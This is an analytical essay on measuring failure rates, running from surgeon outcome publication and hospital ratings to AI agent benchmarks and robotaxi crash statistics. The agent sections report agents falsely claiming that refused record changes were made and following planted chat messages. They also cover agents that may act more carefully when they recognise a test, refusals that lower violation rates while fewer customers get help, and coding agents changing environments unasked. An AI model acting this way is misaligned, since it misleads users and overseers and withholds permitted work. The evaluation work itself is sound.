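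Williams, Modgil and colleagues (2018) reviewed 25 studies in *The effect of consultant outcome publication on surgeon behaviour*. Surveys tended to suggest that surgeons avoided risky patients and exaggerated recorded risks, while studies of regional and national databases mostly did not. Surgeons who dislike publication have a reason to report that it does harm. But many databases contain only patients who had surgery, so they are poorly suited to finding people whom surgeons turned away. The study by Dranove and colleagues carries extra weight because its database also included patients who did not have surgery.

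### Bristol and the publication of surgeons' results in England

The strongest case for looking at death rates comes from Bristol, where too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, raised concerns from 1990, but the hospital continued the operations. A public inquiry reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under the age of one had died between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. The inquiry concluded that the hospital's plentiful data could have prompted questions years earlier, but nobody was clearly responsible for acting on it. As Leivaditis and colleagues note, the inquiry recommended publishing individual surgeons' results.

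Bristol shows the harm done by ignoring high death rates, but not whether the public needs to see them. A regulator or hospital board could have saved the same children by examining the figures and stopping the operations.

Heart surgeons were the first in Britain to publish individual results. In June 2013 England's health service extended the practice to nine surgical specialties. Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues tested its effects in bowel cancer surgery in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection* (2018). They used records of 111,431 people diagnosed between April 2011 and March 2015. Like Dranove and colleagues, they included patients who did not have the operation.

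| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Operations recorded as urgent or emergency, which did not count | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Predicted deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual deaths within 90 days of urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

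The first three rows show no sign that surgeons operated on fewer people, moved operations into a category that did not count, or chose healthier patients. Deaths after planned surgery still fell. If the earlier death rate had continued, about 733 of the later patients would have died, but 552 did. Deaths were already falling before publication, but the decline became significantly steeper afterward.

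Surgeons had less opportunity to manipulate these figures than they might have elsewhere. Death dates came from national records, and surgeons could not edit the audit data themselves. Their professional association also recommended that the anaesthetist grade each patient's fitness before cancer surgery.

The improvement came too soon for patients' choices to explain it. Vallance and colleagues suggest that surgeons and their teams may have taken more care because they knew their results would be public. If so, publication could work even when few surgeons perform enough operations for their own death rates to be informative.

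### Why before-and-after comparisons cannot settle the cause

Publication was introduced for every bowel cancer surgeon in England on the same day, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Vallance and colleagues allowed for the existing decline in deaths by extending the earlier trend, but the trend could have changed for reasons other than publication.

The patients who had urgent or emergency surgery are a partial substitute for a comparison group. Their death rate did not fall, which makes it unlikely that a general improvement in bowel surgery explains the result. But hospitals were also adopting better ways to prepare patients for planned operations, including exercise tests and programmes to speed recovery. Like publication, these would help only the patients whose results counted. The audit had also published results for whole hospitals since 2010,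 so the study measures the effect of adding surgeons' names to results that were already public.

The same problem would be worse for AI agents, because developers replace models often. Suppose a registry started publishing failure rates in the month when most operators switched to a better model, and the average rate fell from 2% to 1.5%. A before-and-after comparison would make the new model's improvement look like an effect of the registry.

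The registry could avoid this by publishing results for a random half of its agents first. Both halves would get new models at about the same time, so a difference between them would be better evidence that publishing had an effect. The comparison might still understate the effect, since operators in the other half would know their results would be published later. The registry should also give operators in both halves the same private feedback. Otherwise, it could not distinguish the effect of publishing results from the effect of measuring them.

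Individual British heart surgeons' results are no longer published, according to *Unit and Outcome Data*, a page from their society, SCTS. The society had once credited public reporting with a 50% improvement in risk-adjusted death rates, according to Digital Health's *Heart surgeons call for more public data*. In a survey of 264 heart and chest surgeons reported by the limbic, a medical news site, 58% opposed publishing individual death rates, and most supported measures for whole teams. Units now review their own results every three months instead of waiting three years, and surgeons can still see their own figures privately through a national portal described in GIRFT's *National Consultant Information Programme (NCIP)*.

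### ProPublica's Surgeon Scorecard

In July 2015 the American news organisation ProPublica published complication rates for about 17,000 surgeons. Its Surgeon Scorecard used Medicare records from 2009 to 2013 and covered eight common planned operations, including hip and knee replacements. ProPublica counted a complication if the patient died in hospital or was readmitted within 30 days with a problem that its medical advisers considered a likely result of the surgery. It adjusted for patients' age and health, used a hierarchical model, and showed each surgeon's rate on a chart with low, medium and high zones.

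That autumn, a group organised by the research institute RAND published a critique. The group included Dimick, Shahian and Pronovost, whose work on hospital death rates appears in earlier sections. They argued that nobody had shown the case-mix adjustment to be adequate, since Medicare's bills contain limited information about how ill patients are. The Scorecard also left out complications that did not lead to death or readmission. And it removed the hospital's own effect from each surgeon's rate, so the rate could understate the risk to a surgeon's patients at a hospital with poor results.

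The group's other main objection was that many surgeons had done too few operations for reliable results, so the chart would put some of them in the wrong zone. ProPublica published rates for surgeons with as few as 20 operations of one type. Even a surgeon with a true complication rate of 6% has a 29% chance of having no complications in 20 operations. The group advised patients not to rely on the Scorecard when choosing a surgeon.

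ProPublica replied that it had shown the uncertainty around each rate, and that its model deliberately pulled the rates of surgeons with few operations towards the average. It also argued that patients had almost no other information on individual surgeons, and that imperfect figures were better than none.

ProPublica's last argument works for a patient who would otherwise choose at random, because even a little information improves the choice on average. It works less well for a patient who would otherwise use better evidence, such as how often the surgeon does the operation. It also does not account for the surgeons whom the chart places in the wrong zone.

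### Medicare's star ratings

Medicare's overall star ratings for hospitals, which began in July 2016, raised a different problem. They combined dozens of measures, including deaths, infections and patients' opinions, into a score of one to five stars. Within each group of measures, a statistical model treated every measure as the result of a single hidden level of quality, and gave most weight to the measures that best fitted this assumption.

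The weights could change sharply when Medicare updated the data. In 2018 Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would drop from five stars to three, largely because the model had shifted most of the weight for safety from one measure to another. Medicare postponed the new ratings. Critics also objected that the ratings compared small hospitals that reported only a few measures with large ones that reported nearly all of them.

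In 2021 Medicare replaced the model with simple averages within each group of measures and began comparing hospitals with others that reported a similar number of groups. The averages still involve a judgement about what matters, but a hospital can see how its score was calculated and why it changed.

A combined score for agents would have the same weakness. Suppose one agent makes refund errors in 1% of sessions and reveals private data in 3%, while another has rates of 2.5% and 1%. With equal weights, their scores are 2.0% and 1.75%, so the second agent ranks higher. If refund errors get three-quarters of the weight, the scores are 1.5% and 2.1%, and the order reverses. A registry should therefore choose its weights openly, based on how much harm each failure does, and show the separate rates as well.

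### How operators might respond to a ranking of agents

The studies above are about surgeons, so applying them to agents is an inference. But operators would have similar incentives and could act on them faster. A surgeon's caution affects one practice, while an operator could change one instruction and make an agent refuse a type of task at every company that uses it.

Refusing hard tasks could improve an agent's rank while making customers worse off. Agent X had 9 failures in 900 low-risk tasks and 12 in 100 high-risk ones, an overall rate of 2.1%. Suppose its operator makes it pass every high-risk task to human staff, who get 15% of them wrong. X's own rate falls to 1%, and its ratio of actual to expected failures falls from 1.21 to 1. But the 1,000 tasks now result in 24 failures instead of 21. As with the heart patients, only someone who follows all the tasks, including the ones the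 agent declined, can see the harm.

A registry could also reduce the penalty for accepting hard tasks. Under SCTS guidance, when two senior surgeons do a risky heart operation together, the result counts towards the unit's record instead of either surgeon's, provided that the unit makes the decision before the day of surgery. A registry could likewise report results on the riskiest tasks for all of an operator's agents together, so that no single agent's rank suffers from taking them.

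Operators could relabel tasks as well as refuse them. They could overstate a task's risk, or remove it from the ranking by calling a failed session a test or saying that a person was in charge. SCTS found that even honest surgeons could disagree about such boundaries. Emergency operations did not count towards a surgeon's published results, but whether an operation was an emergency depended on when someone decided to operate. If one surgeon declined a patient and another agreed to operate the next day, it was unclear which decision mattered. Fixing the labels before a task starts would at least stop operators from reclassifying failures afterwards.

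Some operators would withdraw badly ranked agents. That is useful if the agents are unsafe, but when records are short, some of the withdrawn agents, perhaps including B, will be ordinary ones that had bad luck. An operator could also bring an agent back under a new name, which is much harder for a surgeon. The registry should keep withdrawn agents' records and require operators to disclose when a new agent uses the same model, software and instructions as an old one.

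## Controlled tests of AI agents

A tester can give every AI agent the same tasks, as many times as the budget allows, which is impossible with surgeons. This leaves no differences in case mix to adjust for.

### More tasks or more repeats

Suppose a tester runs an agent N times on each of M tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the agent's average result as

(B + W/N)/M

B, the between-task variance, measures how much the agent's true failure rate differs from task to task. W is the variance of a single run within a task, p(1 − p), averaged over the tasks. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the second.

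For example, an agent might fail in 20% of runs on one task in ten and never fail on the others. Its overall failure rate is 2%, B is 0.0036 and W is 0.016. A tester who has 600 runs available could divide them in several ways.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.57 points |
| 100 | 6 | 0.79 points |
| 20 | 30 | 1.44 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | 1.34 points |

With 20 tasks, the 600 runs are only about as informative as 95 runs on separate tasks. There is also a 12% chance that none of the 20 tasks is risky, and the agent would then look perfect however often the tester repeated them.

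Testers who treat repeated runs of the same task as independent will overstate their precision. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with success rates anywhere between 0% and 100%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5.

Repeating tasks makes more sense when new ones are expensive to write. If writing a task costs as much as c runs, about √(cW/B) runs per task gives the most precise result for a given budget. For the agent above, that is about nine runs per task if writing a task costs as much as 20 runs. If the tester uses the same tasks for 20 agents, the writing cost is spread across them, and the best number falls to about two runs per task for each agent.

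Repeating a test also shows whether an agent always fails on the same tasks. If it does, Rabanser and colleagues point out, an operator can assign those tasks to people, which is impossible if the agent fails unpredictably.

Giving all agents the same tasks also makes estimates of the differences between them more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks affects them all. Suppose a second agent fails in 10% of runs on the same risky tasks. With 20 tasks and 30 runs per task, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 percentage points if the agents share the tasks and 1.6 if each has its own set.

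Evaluators who use the same tasks in each test can also see changes that an average hides. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 104 banking-support tasks before and after extra training. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it did worse on 28 of the tasks.

### HiBayES and very small tests

Some tests are too expensive to repeat often. A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, according to the *HiBayES* page of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The institute developed a hierarchical framework for such tests, and the paper *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

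In its simplest form, the framework treats the number of correct answers in each domain, such as coding, as binomial, and links the domains through a shared distribution:

logit(p) for each domain ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here μ is the average across domains and σ measures how much the domains differ. Analysts can add further levels for AI models and for individual benchmarks within a domain. Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average of the level above.

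Luettgau and colleagues gave three demonstrations, all of capability, not safety. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A simple average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. HiBayES's estimate of overall performance was about midway between the two domains. Neither overall figure suits a company that wants an agent only for coding, which should expect 47% accuracy.

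The second demonstration compared two models on four benchmarks, and HiBayES found much the same differences as ordinary significance tests. The third used GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended tasks that often require web browsing, and ran each task ten times. On most tasks, a model either passed every run or failed every run. A beta-binomial version of the framework, in which each task has its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial version.

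The paper argues that simple error bars are too narrow, but it compares error bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as the 44% to 49% from HiBayES.

The demonstrations also don't show how well the method works with very few data points. Even the GAIA dataset had 11,650 observations. The first demonstration's prior for σ implies that domains differ by only about 0.1 on the logit scale, but coding and reasoning differed by about 1.8. Thousands of answers are enough to outweigh that prior, but with ten questions per domain it would pull the two estimates almost together. A better test would hide most of a large dataset, fit the model to the rest, and check its predictions against the hidden results.

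The paper treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky when records are short. In the earlier shrinkage example, agent A's interval ran from 0.2% to 4.9% and D's from 0.8% to 2.6%, so they would count as equivalent. But A's interval contains D's only because A has so few sessions. To claim equivalence, a tester should first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the real difference is smaller.

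### Nineteen models in a simulated company

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety test that ran 19 models three times each on the same 41 office tasks in October 2026. Era is a product that simulates a company's business systems, including its customer records, support tickets and chat. All the models ran in the same agent software. A gateway let them read data but blocked and recorded any attempt to change it.

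Each task was designed to tempt the agent into misbehaving or trick it into a mistake. In one, a user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic it had done so. The gateway rejected the change, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the record had been updated. In another, planted chat messages said that a solved support ticket had been reopened, and 16 of the 19 models treated them as true at least once.

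Violations appeared in 918 (40%) of the 2,304 runs that ended with an answer. Agents made false claims in 290 of these runs, usually about a change that the gateway had refused. They followed planted text in 266 and sent sensitive data to the wrong people in 249. Code flagged suspicious runs and a person made the final decision on each, so the count excludes any violations the code missed.

The four best models had violation rates of 22% to 24%, too close to rank. Comparing models on the same tasks helped to separate some of the others. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra (15% to 29%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (21% to 37%) overlap, but the same-task comparison put Sol in the second tier, by a margin of about one run.

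These intervals are about as wide as 123 independent runs would give, which is probably too narrow for predicting performance on new tasks. If the outcomes of three runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, GPT-6 Astra's interval would be roughly 12% to 32%.

Two models with almost the same overall rate failed at different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
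| Refunds and order support | 0 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Confidential fields and planted documents | 12 of 36 | 3 of 36 |
| All 41 tasks | 27 of 123 | 26 of 120 |

A buyer with 90% of tasks like the refund tasks and 10% like those in the second row would expect rates of 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 61% for Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer with the opposite mix would expect 30% and 14%, so the overall ranking is of little use to either buyer.

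The results for each kind of work are less certain than they look. For example, the 18 refund runs covered only six tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 failed the same four tasks three times each, the comparison would effectively be four failures in six tasks against none in six, which would fall just short of significance in an exact test.

### What to do with refusals

Sadon and colleagues left out runs that produced no usable answer. The choice affects the order of the four best models.

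| Treatment of unanswered runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Nova Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 21.7% | 22.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |
| Counted as violations | 23.6% | 22.0% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Counted as clean | 21.1% | 22.0% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first or ties for last, depending on how three runs are counted. In all three, it refused to start a task in which a user pressed it to delete records that company policy said to keep. Counting these runs as violations would wrongly penalize the model for making the right decision, while leaving them out would give it no credit.

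Leaving refusals out also lets an agent lower its violation rate by refusing tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 had refused every refund task at the outset, its rate would have fallen from 22% to 14%, although it would have helped fewer customers. Sadon and colleagues guarded against this by including "safe twins", which look like the risky tasks but ask for something proper. They counted declining a safe twin as a violation, which happened in only seven runs.

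An agent can also avoid violations by getting little done. Nova Pro was in the best tier, but it completed only 30 of 122 answered runs correctly, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra. For every 100 tasks completed correctly, Nova Pro had 93 violations and GPT-6 Astra had 31. A registry should report completed tasks, violations and refusals separately, and identify which refusals were justified.

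Grading rules had a larger effect than refusals. Sadon and colleagues decided how to grade messages that an agent sends before learning whether an action worked only after seeing a first version of the results. Their rulings reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. That increase is larger than the full range of rates in the top tier. Testers can avoid suspicion of favouring a model by fixing such rules before they see any scores.

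### Pooling agents built on the same model

A new agent's record would be much longer if it could include the records of other agents built on the same model. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the surrounding software matters, and two studies that tested different combinations of models and software frameworks reached different conclusions about this.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in three frameworks on 580 scenarios, such as managing a calendar or answering customers. The paper concludes that the framework changed a model's average score by at most 2 to 3 points, although its results include a gap of 3.7. Differences between models account for about 92% of the variation among the 18 average scores. With 580 scenarios, chance alone could produce gaps of 2 or 3 points between frameworks.

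Some gaps are larger than the averages show. On email tasks, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86% in the LlamaIndex framework and 69% in LangChain. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes the third framework. The scores measure whether agents chose the right tools and gave correct answers, so they provide little information about harm.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding agents did things nobody had asked for. It measured how often an agent made unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing software, when the task was only to run or test code.

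| Model | smolagents | OpenHands | Agno |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11.0% | 53.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The model accounts for only about 31% of the variation here, the framework for 38%, and the particular combination of the two for the rest. An AI judge made these decisions and agreed with people 92.5% of the time. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable, but a rise from 5% to 53% is far too large to come from the judge's errors.

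This was one of the most extreme results, but the framework also made a difference beyond this case. In coding tasks, the average rate over all 11 kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 8.7% to 16.4% between frameworks, but only from 10.9% to 12.6% between models.

The two studies' results probably differ because Naik and colleagues gave every framework the same instructions and tools, while the frameworks that Do and colleagues tested came with their own tools. Do and colleagues traced many of OpenHands' violations to a file tool that kept write permission even when the task only required reading. If this explanation is right, a model behaves similarly in different frameworks as long as its tools and permissions stay the same.

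The earlier method for estimating a prior gives a rough idea of how much other agents' records are worth. Gemini-2.5-Flash's three rates have a mean of 23% and a standard deviation of 26 points, so

a + b = (0.23 × 0.77)/0.068 − 1 ≈ 1.6

The average for Gemini agents would therefore carry less weight than two sessions of a new Gemini agent's own record. The earlier example gave the average for agents that shared A's model the weight of 100 sessions, which was enough to rank A first. Three frameworks are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that the assumed weight could be far too high.

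For Qwen3-Coder, the framework made no detectable difference to environment changes, so records of those changes could reasonably be pooled across frameworks. But its rate of creating unrequested files ranged from 5.5% in smolagents to 78% in OpenHands. Pooling records for the same model can therefore be misleading for some kinds of failure even when it is safe for others.

A registry should pool records fully only when agents share a model, tools and permissions. For other agents built on the same model, it can use a hierarchical statistical model with an interaction term to estimate from the data how much they have in common.

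### How test conditions differ from use

However precise a test is, it measures failures only on its own tasks. Sadon and colleagues built a trap into every task, and seven of their 41 tasks recreated failures they had already seen. A violation rate of 22% on such tasks does not predict the rate in ordinary office work. If one real request in 100 contained a similar trap and the agent handled all the others properly, it would fail on about 0.2% of requests. Repeating the test would not show how common the traps are, so the operator has to find out from its own requests.

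Agents may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which updates the work by Rabanser and colleagues, describes several leaks in its GAIA tests. File paths contained the benchmark's name, one file held the correct answers, and agents often went straight to websites that had copied the answers. The researchers fixed these leaks, but nobody can be sure that every clue is gone.

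Tests can rank agents in the wrong order if some are more careful when they recognise a test. Suppose one agent breaks rules in 1% of tests and 4% of real sessions for this reason, while another breaks them in 2% of both. The test would rank the first agent as safer, and repeating it would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. In a few tasks, Sadon and colleagues reduced one clue that the agent was being tested by having the gateway report success instead of announcing that the system was read-only. Comparing each agent's behaviour with and without such clues would show how much they affect it.

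Tests provide the least information about rare, serious failures. An agent that completed all 123 runs without a violation would have an upper bound on its failure rate of 2.4% if the runs were independent, and 7% if three runs of a task were no more informative than one. The bound can be much higher for a particular danger. Each model received the request to delete protected records only three times, so a model that refused every time could still attempt the deletion in up to 63% of similar cases. An operator that gives an agent permission to delete records should test that situation far more often, or remove the permission.

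### Composite ratings

The Princeton tracker uses the GAIA and τ-bench benchmarks to rate 15 agents on twelve measures covering consistency, predictability, robustness to small changes and safety. Newer models break fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

Its overall reliability score is a poor guide to which agents break the fewest rules, partly because it leaves safety out. The second-ranked agent has a compliance score of 0.94, and the third-ranked agent has 0.99. If these scores are the shares of runs without a violation, the second-ranked agent broke rules about six times as often. A buyer worried about violations would need the separate scores.

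The rating also depended on a formula whose early version wrongly gave an agent no credit for consistency on a task unless all its runs ended the same way. Four outside readers were able to notice the error because the formula was published, and Princeton University changed the formula to (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five now scores 0.36 on that task instead of zero.

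Even with a correct formula, agents with higher ratings might not fail less in use. An agent that fails every time, for example, gets a perfect score for consistency. Maturity ratings such as AgentStripes have not yet been shown to predict failures either. Their developers could check this with the test described earlier for rankings, using a simple violation rate as one of the rival methods.

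## Incident counts and driverless car crash rates

Much of the public evidence about agents' failures in ordinary use comes from incident databases, which collect news reports and other accounts of harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025. These collections are good for learning what can go wrong, but they omit the interactions that went well. The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

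reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose that D's operator publishes every failure and E's operator publishes one in 20. A database would then list nine incidents for D and six for E, so D would look worse, mostly because its operator publishes more of its failures. If both operators published everything, the counts would be 9 and 120, and E would look 13 times worse, mostly because it is used more. Their observed failure rates are 1.5% for D and 2.0% for E.

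In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this with methods that health agencies use when case reports are late and incomplete. They tested the methods on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing there to report every collision and their yearly mileage. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of months. Its monthly counts correlated at only 0.12 with the collisions companies reported to the state.

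Abraham and colleagues also divided the incidents by California's mileage for December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents hardly changed, while the number per million miles fell by about 0.02 a month. They attributed the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. That is plausible, but chance could easily explain the fall in the rate (p = 0.27), so the data don't show that the cars became safer either. Some of the incidents also seem to have happened outside California, where the miles driven would not count toward the state's total.

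Nobody records how often people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the number of stars that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub. Most AI agents have the same problem unless their operators publish how many sessions the agents handle.

### Waymo and human drivers

Driverless car crashes are better documented than most AI agents' incidents. Since 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required operators to report crashes, and Waymo, one of the operators, also publishes its mileage. But until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact, and one report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or more than $1,000 of damage, and more than half of all crashes go unreported.

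The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) therefore screened the federal reports before comparing them with police records.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports from July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would probably or possibly report to police | 159 |
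| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

In the fourth step, the three researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They kept the 80 crashes they classed as "yes" and the 79 they classed as "maybe", or 22% of the 736.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver, so the 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 crashes per million miles on similar roads. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

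The result depends heavily on the screening. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes before the fourth step, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 "yes" crashes puts Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate. The choice of 64 seems reasonable because the researchers' judgements had some relation to what people reported. Reports mentioned the police in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest.

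The results also varied by city. The differences below come from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), with rates per million miles. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which replace binomial ones when exposure is measured in miles instead of separate sessions.

| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
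| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Austin's figure says very little. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have been 48% below the human rate there instead of 4% above it.

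Waymo's mix of cities does not explain its advantage. If Waymo had crashed at the human rate in each city, it would have had about 192 crashes, three times as many as it did. Differences in where Waymo and human drivers drove within each city are harder to rule out as an explanation. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, but mileage by speed limit is not available for either group, so their crash rates on these roads cannot be compared.

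Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, partly because 31 of its 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be injured.

Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator because only Waymo published enough mileage. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 38 driverless crashes in 2023 that passed the same screening, compared with Waymo's 16. Cruise may have been less safe that year or may have driven many more miles. The counts also depend on operators reporting crashes honestly, and NHTSA later took action against Cruise for failing to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian.

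### Tesla's short record

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported that the service had 14 crashes by January 2026. Tesla reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, and from that figure Electrek (2026) estimated 800,000 by mid-January. That gives 17.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 57,000 miles.

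For a count of 14, the exact 95% interval runs from 7.65 to 23.49. Dividing by 0.8 million miles gives

7.65/0.8 = 9.6 and 23.49/0.8 = 29.4 crashes per million miles

or between one every 105,000 miles and one every 34,000. This range allows only for chance. The mileage is uncertain too. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi had 3 more crashes, now 7 total* had reported Tesla's own figure of 250,000 miles by early November, which is hard to reconcile with 700,000 by the end of that month unless the two figures count different things.

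Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers, based on Tesla's own figures for human drivers, and that the gap was larger with federal figures. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies file crash reports to comply with regulations, and that these reports can support a comparison only if both sides count the same events, measure exposure in the same way, drive in similar conditions and record crashes equally well.

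People don't usually report crashes like Tesla's 14. In two of the latest five, the car backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph, and in another, a bus and a stationary Tesla collided. If 22% of the 14 would be reported to the police, as in the IIHS study, the rate would be about 3.8 per million miles, close to the human rate in Austin. Tesla's share is probably higher, because the federal rule has excluded many trivial crashes since June 2025. Tesla redacts too much of its reports for anyone to repeat the IIHS screening properly. The reported severity of a crash can also change long afterward. Tesla took five months to disclose that a 2 mph collision had put someone in hospital.

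The safety monitors could prevent crashes by intervening, so the record reflects the car and the monitor together. A car without a monitor might crash more often.

Waymo's cars in Austin are a closer comparison for Tesla's than human drivers are, because both companies report crashes under the same federal rule. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 74 Waymo crashes there between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 7.29 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 10.2 crashes per million miles. Tesla's was 1.7 times as high, with an exact 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.1, so chance could explain the difference.

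But Jang probably underestimated Waymo's miles in Austin. The estimate assumes that Austin had 6.3% of recent miles, which was its share of all Waymo's driverless miles through 2025. Waymo drove very little in Austin before 2025, so the city's recent share must be larger. Subtracting the mileage in the IIHS study leaves Austin with about 8.4% of the miles driven in 2025. At that share, Waymo's rate falls to about 7.6 per million, and Tesla's becomes 2.3 times as high, with an interval from 1.2 to 4.1. Whether the difference is statistically significant therefore depends on Austin's assumed share of Waymo's miles.

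### Tesla without safety monitors

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it announced more than 380,000 miles without them and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That did not mean zero crashes, because the federal reports for May and June contained six driverless crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter that tallied the reports through September.

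Motorhead found 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles, so their rate was about 12 crashes per million miles, with an exact interval from 7.7 to 17.9. A remote operator was driving in three of the 24 crashes, so those three count toward the safety record of the whole service but not of the software alone.

The monthly crash count rose from three each in May, June and July to nine in August and six in September because the fleet drove much more. Motorhead took the rise as a sign that the cars were becoming less safe, but the crash rate per mile appears to have fallen. If the two totals are comparable, there were 9 crashes in the first 380,000 miles or slightly more, a rate of up to 24 per million miles, and 15 in roughly the next 1.6 million, a rate of about 9 per million.

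More recent figures are harder to use. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described eight crashes in the first two months of service by the Cybercab, a new Tesla model without a steering wheel or pedals. Calculating a crash rate from that count would require the Cybercab's own mileage.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that it was unclear whether this included miles driven with monitors or during testing. The 43 known crashes over 10 million miles would give a rate of 4.3 per million, about a third of the driverless rate, but the crash count ends in September and the miles may include a different kind of driving.

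### Jang's model

An insurer may have to set a price before a driverless service has any local record. Jang proposes a hierarchical model for this situation, using Waymo crash data from four cities.

Jang first counted Waymo's federal crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, which gave 648 crashes after removing duplicates. Waymo's published totals implied about 116 million miles for the same period, and Jang divided these among the cities. The model treats each crash count as a Poisson draw and estimates the rate from

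log(crashes per million miles) = overall level + road, weather and time-of-day features + city effect + version effect + city-and-version effect

The last two terms let crash rates differ between releases of Waymo's software, and by different amounts in different cities.

As a check, Jang calculated the classical credibility weights described earlier, which determine how much each city's own record counts relative to the overall rate of 5.59.

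| City | Crashes | Estimated million miles | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

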